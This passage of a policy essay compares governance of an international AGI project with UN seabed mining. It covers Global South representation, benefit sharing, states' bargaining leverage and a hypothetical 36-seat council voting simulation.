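Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies because it fears that a global project would be more likely to become authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. The survey gives this fear some support, but public opinion may differ from how governments would vote. The survey also does not justify excluding democracies such as India or Ghana from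 the founding group.

### The case for representation

Few states in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, now take part in AI governance. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the 193 members of the United Nations took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and most of the 118 were from the Global South. The paper calls for Global South states to have a real part in setting agendas, negotiating rules and writing standards.

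Okolo and Raji add the practical argument that countries that do not build AI have to use systems designed for other places and trained on data that often under-represents their languages and cultures. Their governments also come under pressure to adopt rules written elsewhere, especially in the European Union. On this view, representation would help a project notice problems that its founders might miss. But consultation could achieve some of that without giving these countries votes.

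*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) considers a different argument the strongest, namely that AI rules have to be global to be effective because dangerous developers can move to countries that have not accepted them. This gives outside states bargaining power, since both MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI depend on other countries not training powerful models. At present it helps only some of them, because few countries have enough chips to undermine a ban on training such models, and the poorest have almost none. Their cooperation will matter more if the computing power needed for a dangerous model becomes cheaper.

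*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a future in which states that cannot build AGI have nothing to bargain with. Colonial powers needed the labour and resources of the countries they exploited, but an economy run by AGI might need neither, so it could bypass much of the Global South. The paper also describes a better outcome in which cheap expertise lets poor countries skip stages of development. If the worse outcome is at all likely, these states should try to secure enforceable rights before anyone builds AGI.

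Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that promises of benefits will do much by themselves. In global health, they note, countries that supply genetic material for research often do not receive the resulting products, and in outer space, poorer countries remain far behind despite the UN's call for exploration to benefit everyone. They want poorer countries to find leverage and suggest that India could use its huge market to demand better terms. India could probably win something this way, but the gains might go only to India. A small country would need to bargain as part of a group.

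The designers' case against giving outside states control of the whole project is convincing, but it is much weaker against giving them a vote on the terms that concern them most: who is in good standing, how the project divides the free equity, and whether members can reduce the promised benefits. Such votes would not slow research or expose secrets. The United States might refuse even this, but it would be giving up much less than control of the project. Forethought's plan already requires more than a simple majority for decisions on good standing and treaty amendments, so it could require outside states' consent for these without changing how the project makes its other decisions.

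## How far the seabed comparison holds for AGI

Writers on the international governance of AI usually take precedents from nuclear energy, particle physics or climate treaties. They have written much less about the seabed, so the comparison rests mostly on inference from the two records.

### What the two cases share

In both cases most states lack the technology. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries with no developer of frontier AI (the most capable models). By 1982 companies from nine Western-aligned countries had invested in seabed nodules, so AI is probably concentrated in fewer countries than seabed mining was.

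The states with the technology can also refuse to take part. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) thinks an American-led project would consult its allies without giving them formal votes, because votes could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban the most advanced AI instead of building it, but its executive council would also start with only the United States and China as members.

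*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but American membership proved temporary. The 1994 Agreement on the seabed was a similar concession, and it did not secure American membership.

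Outside states are numerous and have a claim to legitimacy in both cases, but they are less organised on AI than they were on the seabed. The Group of 77 negotiated with a common programme and the backing of a General Assembly declaration. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) describes coordination among developing countries on AI, including shared negotiating positions, as underdeveloped. Natorski (2025) points out in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states' international commitments on AI are mostly non-binding.

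### Companies build AI on national territory

No state owned the deep seabed in 1970, so the General Assembly could declare it the common heritage of mankind without taking territory from anyone. AI models have owners, who answer to the governments of the countries where they operate, whereas no government has comparable control over the Area. In June 2026, for example, an American directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

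A moral argument supports treating AI more like the seabed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from transformative technology, partly because inventors build on knowledge that humanity created together. They note that René Cassin, who helped write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind. But they distinguish this claim from a right to a say in governing the technology. A moral claim also lacks the legal force of Article 137 of the Convention, which bars recognition of seabed claims made outside the treaty.

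*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the commons idea to parts of AI, such as training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and pooled computing power. This could work where the owners agree to share, but it gives outside states no way to make an unwilling company share.

Outside states do control their own markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes states that cannot regulate the creation of frontier models but can influence how companies deploy them. It also reports Leicht's objection that using domestic rules to constrain frontier development was always marginal and is now counterproductive. His objection is more convincing for small states. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) observes that a country that hosts no computing power and buys little may have nobody to hold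 accountable.

National control makes it much harder for outside states to secure votes than it was on the seabed. It also makes benefits harder to secure, except for states whose markets matter to the companies.

### The money already exists

*The ISA's approach to equitable benefit sharing* (Gu, 2026) notes that states wrote the Convention before serious mining was possible. Promising a share of the revenue therefore cost nobody any current income. AI companies, by contrast, already have paying customers, and investors expect much larger profits.

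The sums are also much larger in AI. Brookings reports that five American technology companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. To illustrate the scale, a hypothetical 1 per cent levy on that spending would raise $7 billion, more than 60 times the $111 million a year that Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet estimated in royalties from the first seabed mines.

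It is easiest to promise to share profits before they arrive. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI began with a related arrangement that capped investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for a non-profit. By January 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors.

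Because AI already earns income, a share of that income is harder to obtain but far more valuable. Votes are probably harder to obtain too, because builders would be giving outsiders power over a working business. States may find it easier to agree on how to divide profits far above today's level, since those are still hypothetical.

### What AI builders want from other states

A seabed miner wanted internationally recognised title to a site, and only the Authority could provide it. AI companies do not need outsiders to grant them title, because national law already protects their property. They need other things from outsiders, but individual states can sell many of these separately.

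| What outside states can offer | Who has it | Main limit on its bargaining value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the equipment to make them | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | The East Asian suppliers rely on American military protection |
| Electricity and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Canada, Nordic countries | Builders can choose among competing hosts |
| Customers | The European Union, India and other large markets | Small markets have little weight |
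| Minerals | Mineral exporters | Buyers can make separate deals with each exporter |
| Cooperation against misuse | Potentially every state | A state that refuses may also endanger itself |

Belfield thinks America's allies could use their chip industries, skilled workers and energy to win a place in a joint project. They could instead pursue a project without the United States, but he doubts East Asian countries could risk losing American protection. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) says energy may be middle powers' best source of leverage, because it could be the main constraint on AI by 2030.

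Leicht recommends that countries offer sites, money or electricity for American-owned data centres in return for access to frontier models. He argues that the United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power that somebody had already paid for. This gives the host better security than developing states had for the Enterprise's promised funding, which depended on industrial states ratifying the treaty.

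Leicht acknowledges that poorer countries usually have fewer strategic assets to trade. Belfield suggests they might make a deal like the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that provide genetic resources can claim a share of the benefits. Training data or help in preventing misuse could replace genetic resources, but he says the Global South's bargaining power needs further research.

Some countries may be able to play the United States and China against each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) attributes the leverage of "swing states" to their lack of a lasting alignment with either power. But both powers are organising their partners. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, and a Chinese-led cooperation organisation began in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. Brookings describes a draft letter in which the United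 States tells governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The State Department may never send the letter, but such a rule would weaken the swing states' strategy.

States that can sell AGI builders something they need can secure benefits more easily. This helps them much less in gaining voting power, because a builder can bargain with a few suppliers and never need a majority. Similarly, Nauru and Tonga obtained fees for themselves by sponsoring seabed contractors, without increasing other developing states' control.

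### The danger of sharing models

Some American officials and commentators feared that seabed technology could help foreign submarines, but sharing mining equipment would have endangered few people. A powerful AI model could help its users carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology with a country that is behind could encourage it to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

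The risk depends on what the builder shares. Belfield says a joint project could either let users connect to a model it runs centrally or transfer the weights to licensed organisations in each member country. He compares the transfer to sending low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. Central access is safer than transferring the weights.

The dangers of AGI therefore make it much harder to obtain the model itself, which would be the most useful benefit for building an independent AI industry. They are a poor reason to withhold money, however, and Dennis and colleagues consider specialised tools for health care or farming less risky than general-purpose systems.

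The effect on votes is less clear. AGI builders will want only a few trusted people to decide when to release a dangerous system. But they also need other governments to enforce safety rules, and a government may be more willing to enforce rules it helped to make. Those governments could reasonably ask for votes on the rules in return for enforcing them.

### Access is cheap to copy but costly to run

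Only one company can recover a given nodule, but thousands of organisations can use the same AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls models, data and algorithms "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use does not use them up. Chips are physical and scarce, so their owners can more easily stop others from using them.

Running a model requires those chips. Leicht warns that if computing power runs short, American companies may have reasons to serve American customers first. Price can also exclude people. Dennis and colleagues put the cost of moderate use of a leading model through an API at roughly 17 per cent of GDP per person in Ethiopia in early 2025, though prices were falling quickly.

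Access to a model is still easier to share than a mine site, because a provider can add users without giving up its own use of the model. Some sharing has begun without a treaty, whereas the Authority has yet to distribute any mining revenue. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million programme of grants, usage credits and technical help for low- and middle-income countries. But *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* raises the concern that such philanthropy may add to dependence, and recipient governments have no vote on whether a voluntary programme continues.

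### A 36-seat AGI council

Suppose an international AGI project adopted the voting rules of the Authority's Council. In the invented membership below, builders, chip suppliers and large markets replace the seabed's investors, exporters and consumers.

| Group | Members | Votes needed to block as a chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Builders: Canada, China, France, United States | 4 | 3 |
| Chip suppliers: Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea | 4 | 3 |
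| Large markets: Brazil, India, Italy, United Kingdom | 4 | 3 |
| Other developing states | 20 | 11 |
| Developed states in no chamber | 4 | No chamber block |

The council must decide whether to give every member access to the project's best model at cost. Under the Authority's ordinary rule, approval would require two-thirds of the votes and no majority against it in any chamber. If the council instead copied the rule for mining applications, access recommended by its experts would go ahead unless two-thirds of the voters, including a majority of those voting in every chamber, rejected it.

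In each row below, all 36 members vote and everyone not listed as an opponent supports access.

| Opponents of access | If access needs approval | If access needs a rejection to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Approved | Goes ahead |
| United States and China | Approved | Goes ahead |
| United States, Canada and France | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| Eleven states in the developing chamber | Blocked | Goes ahead |
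| Everyone except Brazil and India | Blocked | Goes ahead |

In the last row, Brazil and India save the proposal by splitting the large markets' chamber two to two. The choice of default matters more here than the allocation of seats.

The United States could lose even under the less generous rule. The 20 states in the developing chamber, together with Brazil, China and India, have 23 votes. If either Canada or France abstained along with two chip suppliers, and the other ten members voted against, the council would approve access by 23 votes to ten. The United States would be unlikely to join a council that could outvote it in this way. It might demand a veto of its own. The 1994 Agreement gives every Council member a veto on mining regulations, but not on ordinary decisions.

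If the model ran in American data centres, the US government could prevent access even if developing countries won the vote. A blocking vote would also be weaker than on the seabed, where much of the industry waits if the Authority's Council cannot agree on mining regulations. AGI builders could continue under national law while a council was deadlocked, unless the project had an effective monopoly.

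*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses how devices built into AI chips could help enforce international rules. One option is a mutual veto over development or deployment, which would give lagging states leverage to seek slower development or shared technology. This could turn a vote into real control, but the leading states would first have to accept chips that other countries could help restrict.

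### Objections to benefit sharing

AI may spread widely without any agreement. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's earlier model Llama 2, and that prices for leading models had fallen. Brookings reports that Chinese models close to the frontier are available at very low cost. If these trends continue, special arrangements for access may be unnecessary.

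Leicht gives two reasons for doubt. Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open release, and in cybersecurity or financial trading an older model may be useless against a newer one. In *Import Imperatives* he warns that countries which assume AI will be everywhere may have to scramble for access on coercive terms. The redundancy objection is persuasive for everyday uses such as tutoring, but much less so for defence against cyberattacks. It also leaves out profits, since a country can buy cheap AI, just as it could buy cheap seabed nickel, without receiving any of the producer's income.

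Benefit sharing may also be intractable. Governments would have to send money abroad or companies would have to give up profits, and no international court could easily force them to. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. States would also have to choose between equal shares and shares based on population, which the Authority's members have not settled after more than 30 years.

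Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with internet connections and other basic infrastructure, which could also create customers for the donors' companies. The donors' self-interest makes this aid more realistic than large cash transfers, but current efforts can be very small. The US Export-Import Bank authorised less than $8 million to help other countries buy American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

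The most serious objection for weak states is that a leading country could use the benefits to coerce them. It could exploit their dependence on its models. It could also restrict technology that would otherwise have reached them through the market, then relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a similar strategy, in which great powers trade exclusive access for natural resources or manufacturing capacity.

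Leicht accepts that access will require deep dependence and even "geopolitical submission", but thinks being left behind would be worse. That may be a sensible choice for a country with enough assets to negotiate good terms, but a country without them may have to accept whatever it is offered.

Seabed revenue would be harder to use in this way because the Authority would distribute it under a formula that no single state could change. Payments from an AGI project could have similar protection if an independent international body held the money. Access to a model would lack that protection as long as one government could switch it off.
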